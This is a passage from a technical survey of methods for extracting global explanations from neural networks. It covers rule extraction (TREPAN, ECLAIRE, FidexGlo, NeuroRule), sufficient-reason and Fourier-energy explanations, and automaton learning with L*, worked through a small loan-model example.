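$$\text{coverage}=\Pr[a(U)=1],\qquad \text{validity}=\Pr[e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1],$$

and sharpness, which is one minus the chance that a random word has some other score in the same range. Sharpness is there to penalise claims like "the score is between −1 and 1", which are always valid and tell the reader nothing.

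The "memorable" rule has 1.6% coverage, 99.8% sharpness and 3.1% validity, so it is almost always false. To reach 90% validity, Zhou and colleagues had to widen its range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced sharpness to 28.6%. The natural belief that words like "the" and "of" barely matter was also often wrong, since only 64% of their scores fell between −0.05 and 0.05.

They also simulated the usual practice of reading 1, 10 or 30 explanations and drawing conclusions. With ten explanations, only one of the ways they tried of stating a general rule for positive words or for stop words reached 80% validity, and it used randomly chosen cases. Choosing the cases by submodular pick, as SP-LIME does, generally lowered validity, because it selects for variety and so shows too few of the common words that make up most of a text.

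Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules for the same classifier, using 300 sentences to tune them and 1,910 others to test them. Together the rules covered every word, with 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness. A random score would fall in the stated ranges about 74% of the time, so the rules capture only a crude part of the behaviour despite their high validity. For a second model, which judges whether two questions mean the same thing, eleven rules reached 90.0% validity and 29.1% sharpness. Each set took about three hours of human work, which is modest for an audit. The low sharpness is itself a useful finding, because it shows how little the rules narrow down the model's behaviour.

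ExSum comes close to providing the readable, tested statements that most whole-model numbers lack. But its statements are about attribution scores, and they can be true even when their obvious reading is false. For the loan model, the rule "low debt has a SHAP score between 0.25 and 0.75" applies to one answer in six. Its validity is 100% and its sharpness is 75%, far above the 26.2% and 29.1% that Zhou and colleagues' two complete rule sets reached for text. Debt has no effect on the decision for applicants without a high income, but a reader would take the rule to mean that low debt always helps an applicant.

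## How are rules for the whole network extracted, and how faithful are they?

GLocalX and CFIRE build global rules out of many local explanations. An older family of methods learns rules for the whole network directly. Researchers still sort these methods into three kinds, following Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995). Pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs alone, decompositional methods derive them from its internal units, and eclectic methods use both. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) gives examples of each kind.

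Only pedagogical methods are model-agnostic. Decompositional methods need white-box access, and the eclectic methods that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues cite either assume a network with one hidden layer or need control over its training. An outside auditor usually can't meet either condition.

The simplest pedagogical method takes existing data, replaces every true label with the network's prediction, and trains an ordinary decision tree on the result. Its weakness is that each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next one. A tree that splits 1,000 examples in half at each level has about 31 left in each branch after five levels.

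### TREPAN step by step

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, gets around this by querying the network for more examples wherever the tree needs them. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the training data with the network's answers.
2. Before splitting a branch, check that enough examples reach it. If too few do, create new ones by drawing a random value for each feature, subject to the conditions that lead to the branch, and query the network for their labels.
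3. Find the single yes/no question that best separates the network's answers. Then try adding conditions to turn it into an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions.
4. Make a branch a leaf, with one fixed answer, if the network very probably gives the same answer to every input that reaches it.
5. Expand next the node $n$ with the highest value of $\mathrm{reach}(n)\times[1-\mathrm{fidelity}(n)]$, and stop when the tree reaches a size limit.

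In step 5, reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node's priority is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive there and on which the tree disagrees with the network. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity quickly, but it puts small groups last. A node that 1% of inputs reach, with 50% fidelity, has a priority of 0.005, while one that half of all inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, has a priority of 0.025. If the tree reaches its size limit before the smaller node is split, that group never gets a rule of its own.

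Step 2 draws each feature separately, so it ignores most correlations between features. In the loan pool where low debt and long history always occur together, TREPAN would create applicants who have only one of the two. An auditor needs these applicants to find out which of the two the model uses, but part of the tree's limited size is then used to classify applicants the lender never sees.

### A short rule that the search misses

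The exact tree for the loan model has four leaves, a depth of two and 100% fidelity. It splits on income first, then on debt for applicants with high incomes and on history for the others.

A greedy learner, which picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, doesn't find this tree. The model approves half of the applicants with high incomes and half of the rest, so splitting on income gives no information about the decision. Splitting on debt reduces the uncertainty by 0.19 bits, because the model approves three of the four low-debt rows and only one of the four high-debt rows. Splitting on history reduces it by the same amount. If the learner starts with debt, approving low debt and refusing high debt gives 75% fidelity. A second level doesn't improve this, because each branch still has one row wrong whether the learner splits on income or history next. The greedy tree needs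 a depth of three and six leaves to reach 100%.

An auditor who stopped at depth two to keep the tree readable would report 75% fidelity and might wrongly conclude that the model has no short exact description. More queries would not help, because the eight rows already cover every possible input. The search simply missed the exact tree. Trying every full tree of depth two would find it, and that is feasible here because there are only 12 ways to choose the questions. With 30 yes/no features, there are 25,230 ways at depth two and about 15.5 billion at depth three. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) notes that Golea proved in 1996 that extracting rules from layered networks is NP-hard in general. Practical extractors therefore use searches that can miss the best answer.

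TREPAN's m-of-n tests can help in this case, but the result depends on how the search breaks a tie. Starting from "low debt", the search can extend the test to "high income and low debt" or "low debt and long history", and either raises the gain from 0.19 to 0.31 bits. If it picks the test with income, one further test ("no high income and long history") gives a tree that matches the network exactly. If it picks the test with history, the tree still gets one of the eight rows wrong after the next test, so its fidelity is 87.5%.

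### What the internal layers add

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduce ECLAIRE, a method that uses the network's hidden layers to extract rules. For each layer, it first learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then checks for which training inputs the whole "if" part of each rule is true, and learns a second set of rules that predict from the input features whether it is true. Substituting the second set into the first gives rules that predict the network's answer from the input features. ECLAIRE pools these rules from all layers and predicts by majority vote.

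Working through the hidden units avoids the greedy search's problem on the small loan network from the first section. One hidden unit is active only for applicants with high income and low debt, and the other only for applicants with a long history but without high income. A greedy learner that works on these two units gets every decision right with two splits. "The first unit is active" then translates into "high income and low debt", which a greedy learner finds easily because each condition is informative by itself. The rule for refusals is harder to translate because it requires both units to be inactive, which is the negation of the whole loan rule.

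So eight queries give all the information about the loan decisions that the hidden layer contains, but the hidden layer breaks the problem into parts that a simple search can handle. How well this works depends on the weights. The second loan network described earlier makes the same eight decisions, but its units detect the two kinds of refusal, so refusals would be easy to extract from it and approvals hard. A large trained network may have no unit that corresponds to any part of a readable rule.

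ECLAIRE's main advance is speed. Two earlier methods for networks of any depth, DeepRED and REM-D, work backwards one layer at a time and replace each condition of a rule separately. A rule with four conditions, each with five possible replacements, becomes $5^4=625$ combinations, and the next layer multiplies them again. ECLAIRE replaces all four conditions together, so the alternatives add up instead of multiplying. With a standard tree learner, its running time grows as $O(dN^3m)$, where $d$ is the number of hidden layers, $N$ the number of training examples and $m$ the width of the widest layer. Doubling the data can therefore still take eight times as long. On tasks from breast cancer prognosis to particle detection, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report more accurate and smaller rule sets than the two earlier methods, for a small fraction of the computation.

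### Five extractors on fifteen networks

Vilone and Longo trained networks with two hidden layers on 15 public data sets and compared five rule extractors that only need to query the network. They limited TREPAN's trees to a maximum size of 15. C4.5Rule-PANE trains a tree on data relabelled by the network, with randomly generated inputs added. REFNE looks for rules with at most three conditions. RxREN and RxNCM examine one feature at a time, so every rule they produced had a single condition. On the loan model, no set of single-condition rules could exceed 75% fidelity.

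The researchers scored each rule set on eight metrics: fidelity, accuracy on the true labels, coverage, robustness to small changes in the input, number of rules, average rule length, the share of classes that the rules can predict, and overlap between rules. The results for C4.5Rule-PANE and TREPAN show how differently two tree-based methods can describe the same network:

| Data set | C4.5Rule-PANE: fidelity | Rules | TREPAN: fidelity | Rules |
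|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar candidates | 99.7% | 550 | 99.2% | 2 |
| Bank marketing | 98.5% | 1,079 | 97.0% | 2 |
| Census income | 97.9% | 1,152 | 90.0% | 9 |
| Forest cover type | 77.0% | 150,534 | 44.8% | 9 |
| Images of 26 capital letters | 79.8% | 13,826 | 14.8% | 4 |

TREPAN came within five percentage points of its rival on six of the 15 data sets, using at most nine rules each time. Its worst result came from being limited to four rules, which can give at most four different answers. If the network's answers are spread evenly over 26 letters, no set of four rules can agree with it on more than 4/26 of inputs, or about 15.4%.

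For each data set, Vilone and Longo applied the Friedman test to the eight metrics to check whether some methods ranked consistently higher than others. The differences were significant at the 5% level for only one data set, on credit card defaults, where REFNE seemed to be the worst. They concluded that no method is always superior.

That conclusion is fair for someone who values all eight metrics equally, but it shouldn't reassure an auditor who cares about fidelity. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets. If five methods were equally good, the chance of the same one winning every time would be about one in six billion. This result didn't show up in the test because a method that ranks first on fidelity and last on size ends up in the middle overall.

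They also suspected a trade-off between the size of a rule set and its other qualities, but dropped the idea because the correlations were only moderate. However, the correlations pooled easy and hard data sets, and a hard data set can produce a long rule set with low fidelity, which could hide a trade-off. Within every data set, C4.5Rule-PANE had both more rules and higher fidelity than TREPAN. This suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove one, since the two methods differ in more than the number of rules they produce. A large rule set can also have low fidelity, as when REFNE produced 16,173 rules with a fidelity of 17% on brain-wave recordings.

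### Rules for image networks

Extracting rules from image networks is harder because their inputs are hundreds or thousands of pixels. For each training example, the FidexGlo algorithm of Bologna and colleagues builds a rule by adding conditions one at a time, always choosing the threshold that most increases fidelity. The rule is complete when every training example that meets its conditions gets the same answer from the network. The algorithm then sorts the rules by how many examples they cover and keeps the most general ones until every example has a rule.

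FidexGlo cannot work from queries alone, because it takes its candidate thresholds from a layer that rounds each pixel to one of a fixed number of levels. Bologna and colleagues placed this layer at the front of each image network before fine-tuning it. If an auditor added such a layer to an existing network, the rules would explain a slightly different network.

Each rule is readable on its own. A rule for the digit 0, for example, requires bright pixels along the left arc and dark pixels in the hole. But a complete set for handwritten digits has about 6,000 rules, and extracting such a set can take 13 hours on 128 processors.

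*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version in which a condition can also concern a patch of the image, such as "the patch here has at least a 68% probability of belonging to a 0". A separate small network calculates these probabilities. With these conditions, 1,825 rules reached 99.05% fidelity on the digits, compared with 96.4% for the pixel rules. The comparison is only rough because the networks also differ, but it shows that the number of rules depends on what a single condition can express. Part of the complexity has moved from the rule list to the network that scores the patches, and nobody has explained that network. One rule for trucks includes the probability that a certain patch belongs to a frog, perhaps because of its colours.

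### When only the network is available

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search instead of a greedy one. The search starts with 100 candidate rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombines and mutates the ones that best match the network's answers. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The tests used small networks for three medical tasks (breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes). Each network was trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, with the extreme cases held back.

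For breast cancer with the 80% split, favouring short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5, while accuracy on held-out patients stayed at 94.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy on the true diagnoses rather than fidelity to the network, but the two are equal here because the network made no errors on these patients. They picked each run's rule set by its accuracy, which may slightly inflate the result.

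Elsewhere, accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. With the 90% split on diabetes, the network was right 72.6% of the time and the short rule sets 71.6%. With two possible answers, they could agree on anywhere from 44% to 99% of patients, depending on how often they err on the same ones.

In another experiment, the researchers pretended that the training data were lost. They drew random values within each feature's known range, queried the network, and evolved rules from its outputs. This comes closest to what an outside auditor can do. Accuracy on real patients fell by varying amounts, from 89.9% to 82.4% with the 95% split on breast cancer, but only from 71.2% to 70.5% with the 90% split on diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and that the rules copy this behaviour. If so, the rules may describe the network well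 over all possible inputs and less well over actual patients. Whether they are better than rules evolved from the training data depends on which distribution of inputs the auditor cares about.

The CoBoT algorithm, from *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026), guarantees that its rules agree with the network on every recorded input. It stores rules as boxes, each limiting up to three features to a range of values, and revises them whenever a new observation contradicts them. For a network that sorts abalone, a shellfish, into three age groups, 20 boxes were enough to match all 4,177 recorded answers.

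The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the boxes aren't a stand-alone surrogate for the network. To find the box for an input, CoBoT runs LIME on that input to find which features matter, then checks the box's label against the network's answer. The score also covers only recorded inputs. A better guide to new inputs is the number of observations that forced a revision when they arrived, which was 187, or 4.5%.

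Researchers can also extract rules from language models, at least when the models act as classifiers. Ozaki and colleagues extracted their decision trees, mentioned earlier for their statistical guarantee, from language models. Kodavanti and colleagues leave language models to future work and suggest starting with the numerical codes these models assign to words.

### Does higher fidelity need more rules?

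| System | Data | Access needed | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FidexGlo | Wall cracks | Added input layer | 99.3% | 1,104 rules |
| FidexGlo | Handwritten digits | Added input layer | 96.4% | 6,082 rules |
| FidexGlo | Happy or unhappy faces | Added input layer | 93.1% | 6,765 rules |
| FidexGlo with patches | Handwritten digits | Network built for the purpose | 99.05% | 1,825 rules |
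| FidexGlo with patches | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Network built for the purpose | 76.6% | 22,233 rules |
| NeuroRule | Breast cancer, 80% split | Queries and training inputs | 94.7% | 1.5 conditions |
| CoBoT | Abalone | Queries and recorded inputs | 100% of recorded inputs | 20 rules |

Across different tasks, the longest rule set in the table has the lowest fidelity, because hard tasks need many rules and still leave many cases wrong. Measuring the trade-off between size and fidelity requires comparing rule sets of different sizes for the same network. For the loan model, the best tree with one leaf has 50% fidelity, the best with two or three leaves has 75%, and the best with four has 100%. If the search always finds the best tree, fidelity can never fall as the size limit rises.

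Extractors often return much longer descriptions than necessary. The greedy loan tree has 87.5% fidelity with four leaves and needs six to reach 100%. NeuroRule's unrestricted search used about 25 times as many conditions for breast cancer as the restricted one, with no gain in accuracy. The length of a rule set depends partly on the extractor and the kinds of conditions it uses, so a network with a long rule set may still have a shorter description.

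At the opposite extreme, a rule set can be so specific that it records the network's past answers more than it describes how the network behaves. On CIFAR-10, the average rule covers six of the 50,000 training images. The algorithm keeps adding rules until the set agrees with the network on every training image, but fidelity drops to 76.6% on new images.

### Where the disagreements lie

Even the 76.6% fidelity on CIFAR-10 overstates how well the rules match the network, because Boutay and colleagues count the rule set as agreeing with the network when no rule applies to an image. This happens for 24.4% of the test images. On the rest, the rules agree with the network about 69% of the time. The same correction lowers fidelity from 91.5% to 89.9% for the faces and makes almost no difference for the digits.

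If an input matches rules for different classes, FidexGlo keeps only the rules for the class that the network predicted. The resulting fidelity is the share of inputs for which at least one matching rule agrees with the network. Someone who had the rules but not the network couldn't always tell which rule to follow.

A rule set can also have high fidelity even if it gives every input the same answer. In Vilone and Longo's experiment on credit card defaults, RxREN produced a single rule that predicts the same outcome for every customer, and its fidelity was 92.5%. TREPAN's three rules, which averaged 12 conditions each, also had a fidelity of 92.5%.

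One remedy is to report fidelity for each leaf, so that a user can judge how far to trust each rule. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's answer to an input that reaches it. Their tool answers questions about a model by reasoning over a surrogate tree, and they call it model-agnostic only on the condition that the surrogate's fidelity is high.

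Fidelity figures for each leaf can still hide where the surrogate fails if the tree omits a relevant feature. In the pool where 90% of applicants have high incomes, the surrogate "approve low debt, refuse high debt" has 95% fidelity in both leaves. All its errors are on the other 10% of applicants, but the leaf figures don't show this because the tree doesn't split on income.

An auditor can find this group by extracting a second tree that predicts where the surrogate and the model disagree. With all eight loan rows equally likely, the two disagree on none of the high-income rows and on half of the others. Income is now the most informative first split, so the greedy search selects it, although it missed income when predicting decisions. Reporting both trees would take few extra queries and would often be more useful than reporting fidelity to another decimal place.

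If the true labels are known, an auditor can also work out whether the network or the rules are wrong more often when they disagree. On the happy and unhappy faces, the network was right on 90.8% of test images and the rules on 86.2%. Where they agreed, they were right on 91.4% of images. These figures imply that when they disagreed, the network was right and the rules wrong about 83% of the time.

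### Why not use a readable model from the start?

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should avoid these difficulties by using models that are interpretable by design. Besides raising the objection about faithfulness discussed earlier, she argues that the difference in accuracy between interpretable models and black boxes is often negligible on tabular data with meaningful features. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This matters because many organisations accept black boxes on the assumption that interpretable models predict worse.

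The medical experiments of Kodavanti and colleagues support her on this point, although their aim was to explain networks. As a baseline, they evolved rule sets from the true diagnoses without using the network. With the preference for short rule sets, these had 3 to 11 conditions on average and were only 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the network on ordinary held-out patients. On the extreme cases, they were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. On ordinary patients, rules that copied the network were more accurate than rules learned from the diagnoses in only four of nine comparisons. A hospital that wanted short rules for these tasks would have gained little from training a network first.

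Rule sets are a much poorer substitute for image networks. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92.7% of test images correctly and the extracted rules 72.8%, even though the network's own answer was used when no rule applied. So Rudin's advice is easiest to follow for models like the loan model, whose rules are also the easiest to extract.

Her advice is for people choosing a model, and an auditor usually has no such choice. If a lender has used a network for three years, replacing it with a readable model doesn't show how the network treated the people it refused. Müller and colleagues make their case for situations like this, where a fixed model is already in use and developers, operators and outside auditors ask different questions about it over several years. A readable replacement may also be impossible to train if the original data are private or lost, because the network is then the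 only source of information left.

A rule set can be useful in an audit without being perfect. If it disagrees with the network on one applicant in ten, it can't replace the network, but the disagreements give the auditor a list of cases to examine more closely.

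## Which global explanations carry a mathematical guarantee?

A rule extractor can measure how often its rules agree with the network, but it usually can't show that they are the best possible rules for a set of that size. The greedy search that missed the loan model's exact tree gave no sign that a better tree existed. For some kinds of global explanation, researchers have proved that a search finds the best answer or comes within a stated distance of it. Several of these proofs concern explanations that contain less information than a rule set, the simplest being a list of features that are enough to determine the model's output.

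### Sufficient reasons

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define such lists both for single inputs and for whole models. A set of features $S$ is a local sufficient reason for an input $x$ if fixing those features at their values in $x$ also fixes the output:

$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every input }z.$$

The left-hand side is the model's output for an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. Both of the loan applicant's anchors with precision 1 (income with debt, and debt with history) are sufficient reasons. Income with history is not one, because debt could still change the decision.

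A global sufficient reason has to pass this test at every input. For the loan model, only the full set of three features passes, since each one changes the decision for some applicants. In general, a global sufficient reason must include every feature that changes the output for even one input. For a large network, that may be nearly all of them.

Probabilistic versions are less strict. Locally, $S$ only has to preserve the output with probability at least $\tau$,

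$$\Pr\nolimits_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]\ge\tau,$$

which is the condition that an anchor's precision has to meet. Globally, the average of this probability over all inputs has to reach $\tau$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[\Pr\nolimits_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]\Bigr]\ge\tau.$$

The relevance of $S$, written $v(S)$, is the chance that the model gives two applicants the same decision. The first applicant is picked at random, and the second is picked at random from those who gave the same answers as the first to the questions in $S$. The model approves three quarters of low-debt applicants, so two of them get the same decision with probability $(3/4)^2+(1/4)^2=0.625$. The probability is the same for high-debt applicants, so the relevance is 0.625 when $S$ contains only debt.

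Shorter explanations are easier to read, but "shortest" can mean two things. A set of features is subset-minimal if removing anything from it lowers its relevance below $\tau$. It is smallest if no set with fewer features reaches $\tau$. For example, if the rule is "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$" and all three are true, then $x_1$ alone is a strict local reason, and so are $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the first is smallest.

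### Why averaging makes the search easier

Bassan and colleagues' search starts with all the features. At each step it removes the feature whose removal lowers the relevance least, and it stops when any further removal would take the relevance below $\tau$. (The printed pseudocode stops as soon as one feature is indispensable, which is too early, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

The result is guaranteed to be subset-minimal only if removing features never raises the relevance. Otherwise the search could stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, although two could be removed together. For single predictions, removing a feature can raise the relevance. Fixing the loan applicant's history preserves the decision with probability 0.75, but fixing income as well lowers this to 0.5, because the model refuses half of the high earners with long histories.

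Averaging over all inputs removes the problem. For a model with two outputs, adding a yes/no feature $t$ to $S$ changes the relevance by

$$v(S\cup\{t\})-v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[2q(1-q)(g_1-g_0)^2\bigr].$$

The average runs over groups of inputs that share the same answers to $S$. Within a group, $q$ is the share of inputs with the answer "yes" to $t$, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the approval rates for "yes" and "no". No group can contribute a negative amount, because the difference is squared. Adding income to history raises the relevance by 0.125, from 0.625 to 0.75, because $q$ is ½ in both groups and the approval rates differ by ½. The figure falls for the first applicant but rises for every low earner. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding features to the set never lowers relevance, for any number of output classes, for continuous features, and for any reference distribution.

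With 30 features, the search compares at most 465 of the more than a billion possible sets. Computing the relevance of even one set can be infeasible if the reference distribution covers every possible input. On a fixed dataset, the model labels each row once, and the search then groups the rows and counts the matching decisions. The search therefore runs in polynomial time (no faster growth than a fixed power of the problem's size) for any model that is quick to query. It submits no inputs of its own, so it can run on a log of past decisions.

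For single predictions, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even on a fixed dataset. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find one for every such model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Arenas and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as readable.

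So explaining the whole model is easier here than explaining one prediction, because the global condition is weaker. A set can meet it on average while doing badly for particular inputs.

Guarantees about the smallest set are also weaker. If the features are independent, a search that adds one feature at a time finds a global reason whose size is within some factor of the smallest. This factor depends on the size of the dataset and on how much a feature's contribution varies with the features already chosen, so strong interactions weaken the guarantee. For single predictions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row.

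### What the guarantee covers

On the loan model with $\tau=0.75$, the search returns two features, and any of the three pairs qualifies. Suppose it returns income and debt. Their values determine the decision for high earners but leave it at even odds for everyone else, and the average of 0.75 doesn't show this difference.

There can also be a huge number of equally valid answers. For a majority vote over 31 yes/no features, with a suitable threshold, about 300 million sets are subset-minimal. An auditor who sees only one of them could easily think that the features outside it don't matter.

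The guarantee applies only to the rows in the dataset. In the pool where low debt and long history always occur together, debt alone has a relevance of 1, although the model ignores debt for low earners. Small datasets can inflate relevance even without correlations, because every applicant counts as a match for themselves, even when nobody else shares their answers. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and ten yes/no features have no bearing on its decisions. The true relevance of those features is 0.5. On a dataset of 1,000 random applicants they would score about 0.82, because they allow 1,024 combinations of answers, about one per applicant. Five such features would score about 0.52. An auditor who can query the model can avoid this error by generating new applicants who share the chosen answers.

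Above all, the search returns a set of features, not a rule. Income, debt and history have a relevance of 1 both for the loan model and for the lender who reverses its rule. To get a rule, an auditor has to list every combination of answers to the chosen questions and record the model's usual decision for each and how often the model makes it. Three yes/no questions give a table of eight lines, which is still readable, but ten give 1,024 lines.

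### Relevance as Fourier energy

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset with many features covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it may miss how features interact. They use a reference distribution in which every combination of answers can occur and the features are independent. An exact formula then gives the relevance of a set $K$:

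$$v(K)=\frac{1+W_K}{2}.$$

Here $W_K$ is the model's Fourier energy on $K$. The model can be written as a sum of products of features, such as the earlier formula $\tfrac12D+\tfrac12C+\tfrac12HD-\tfrac12HC$ for the loan model. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely for every feature, $W_K$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in $K$. With unequal probabilities, the terms need rescaling, but the formula for relevance stays the same.

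To see why it works, we can code the decisions as +1 and −1, so that the product of two decisions is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Adding 1 to the average product and halving the result gives the chance of agreement. For two independent applicants with the same answers to $K$, the average product is the square of their group's mean decision. Taking that mean averages over the features outside $K$, which removes every term that contains one of them and leaves only the terms inside $K$. These terms are uncorrelated, so the average of the squared mean across groups is the sum of their squared coefficients.

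| Features | Energy | Relevance | Fidelity of the best rule that uses only these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or income alone | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Debt alone, or history alone | 0.25 | 0.625 | 75% |
| Any two | 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Adding a second feature raises the relevance, but no rule on two features has higher fidelity than the best rule on debt alone. Relevance and fidelity are still related. For a model with two outputs, the best rule's error always lies between $(1-v(K))/2$ and $1-v(K)$.

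### Finding the large terms with queries

A model with $d$ yes/no features has $2^d$ possible terms, too many to estimate one by one. Koriche and Bounia's spectral explainer adapts an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour from 1993 that finds the large ones:

1. Group the terms by which of the first few features they contain. Estimate each group's total energy by querying the model on pairs of inputs that share all their remaining features.
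2. Discard groups with little energy, split the others by the next feature, and repeat until each group is a single term. The energies add up to 1, so only a limited number of groups can be large at any stage.
3. Drop the features that have little influence in the surviving terms.
4. Try every set of at most $k$ remaining features, and return the one with the most energy.

A log of decisions rarely contains the pairs that the first step needs, so investigators must be able to choose inputs. If they can, the algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the relevance of the set it returns is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest relevance of any set of $k$ features. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features but exponentially with $k$.

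Greedy search, which adds features one at a time, can fail where the spectral explainer succeeds. Suppose a model approves applicants who answer "yes" to an even number of three particular questions. Any one or two of those questions have a relevance of only 0.5, so greedy search has no basis for picking any of them. On artificial models of this kind, the spectral explainer found the right features in all 130 runs. Greedy search found them in 7 of the 120 runs that had at least two relevant features. In another test, one extra feature helped a little by itself. Greedy search picked it first and then usually stopped, because adding any other single feature didn't improve the result.

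Greedy search did much better on trained networks. Koriche and Bounia trained small networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, all reduced to yes/no questions, and asked for explanations of one to five features. The spectral explainer found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, and greedy search found it in 211. The spectral explainer's relevance was at most 0.004 below the best, compared with 0.018 for greedy search. On the five datasets in the main comparison, a spectral run with five features took 4 to 41 minutes, while greedy search took a fraction of a second. Greedy search therefore seems good enough for a first look at tabular data, although it is less consistent. It returned the same set in all six repeats for only 24 of the 45 combinations of dataset and explanation size, compared with all 45 for the spectral explainer.

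For the German credit data, the best three questions were whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan's duration is above 18, and whether savings are below 100. Two random applicants with the same three answers get different decisions from the network 24.7% of the time. So even the best rule based on these questions would mispredict the network's decision for between 12% and 25% of applicants.

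### How much the theorem adds

The experiments are a weak test of the guarantee because the tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.35. Relevance can't fall below 0.5 for a model with two outputs, so wherever the best set scores 0.85 or less, even an empty set of features would be within tolerance. With five features, this was true of four of the nine datasets. Greedy search, which has no guarantee in this setting, also stayed within tolerance in every run. The tiny gaps that Koriche and Bounia observed are much better evidence for the method than its staying within tolerance.

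Tightening the tolerance to 0.05 would multiply the number of queries by about 2,400. The researchers already used only a hundredth of the samples their theorem requires, after finding in trial runs that even fewer were enough, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the runs they report.

Even so, a run with 20 features and a limit of five needed about 35 billion queries. Twenty yes/no features allow only 1,048,576 different inputs, and querying each once would give every coefficient exactly. Koriche and Bounia enumerated all the inputs to find the true best sets. At their settings and a limit of five features, the explainer needs fewer queries than full enumeration only when there are about 36 features or more. At around 60 features, a run takes several hours and the guarantee becomes trivial, because the energy is spread so thinly that step 3 discards every feature and the tolerance is larger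 than any improvement over an empty set. The theorem therefore seems useful to an auditor only within a narrow range of feature counts. That range could widen, since the trial runs suggest that the required sample sizes are far larger than necessary.

The assumption of independent features also produces impossible inputs. On the COMPAS data, the best three questions were whether a person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and belongs to the "less than 25" age category. Independent sampling generates people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the network's outputs for them count towards the relevance.

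### Learning an automaton from queries

All of this assumes a fixed list of features, but networks that read text or code accept inputs of any length. A global explanation of such a network can be a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. Because an automaton classifies every string, it can replace the network, which a set of features can't do.

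The loan model can be written as an automaton that reads the applicant's answers in the order income, debt, history. After "no" to income, the debt answer makes no difference, so "no, yes" and "no, no" lead to the same state. In the smallest automaton, two strings share a state exactly when every continuation leads to the same decision for both. The loan rule needs seven states if the automaton rejects everything except the approved three-answer strings.

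Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from trained networks with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* relies on two kinds of query. A membership query submits a string and returns "accept" or "reject", so it is an ordinary black-box query. An equivalence query submits a whole automaton and returns either confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. The algorithm works as follows:

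1. Keep a table with a row for each string that leads to a known state and a column for each ending tried so far. Fill each cell by querying the network on the row's string followed by the column's ending.
2. Extend each row's string by every possible symbol. If the answers for an extended string match no existing row, add it as a new state.
3. When every extension leads to a known state, build the automaton and submit it to an equivalence query.
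4. If a counterexample comes back, use it to add an ending that separates strings the automaton had wrongly merged, and return to step 2.

On the loan model, L\* starts with the empty ending. The model approves only strings of three answers, so the first queries all return rejections and the algorithm builds a single state that rejects everything. A counterexample such as "yes, yes, yes" then forces it to try longer endings and separate more states.

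L\* finds the smallest exact automaton in time polynomial in its number of states, provided membership and equivalence queries always return correct answers (*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2024). Membership queries alone generally can't identify a whole language (*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, 2026). But nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly for an arbitrary network.

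Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by looking inside the network. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. They grouped similar hidden states together, treated the groups as a second automaton, and looked for strings on which the two automata disagreed. They then ran the network on those strings to see which automaton was wrong. Every counterexample found this way is real, but finding none doesn't prove that the first automaton matches the network. The method also needs white-box access.

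The black-box alternative is to draw random strings from a reference distribution and compare the automaton's outputs with the network's. Any string on which they disagree serves as the counterexample, and if a large enough sample contains none, the search stops. Mayr and Yovine applied this approach to neural networks in 2018.

### What "probably approximately correct" means

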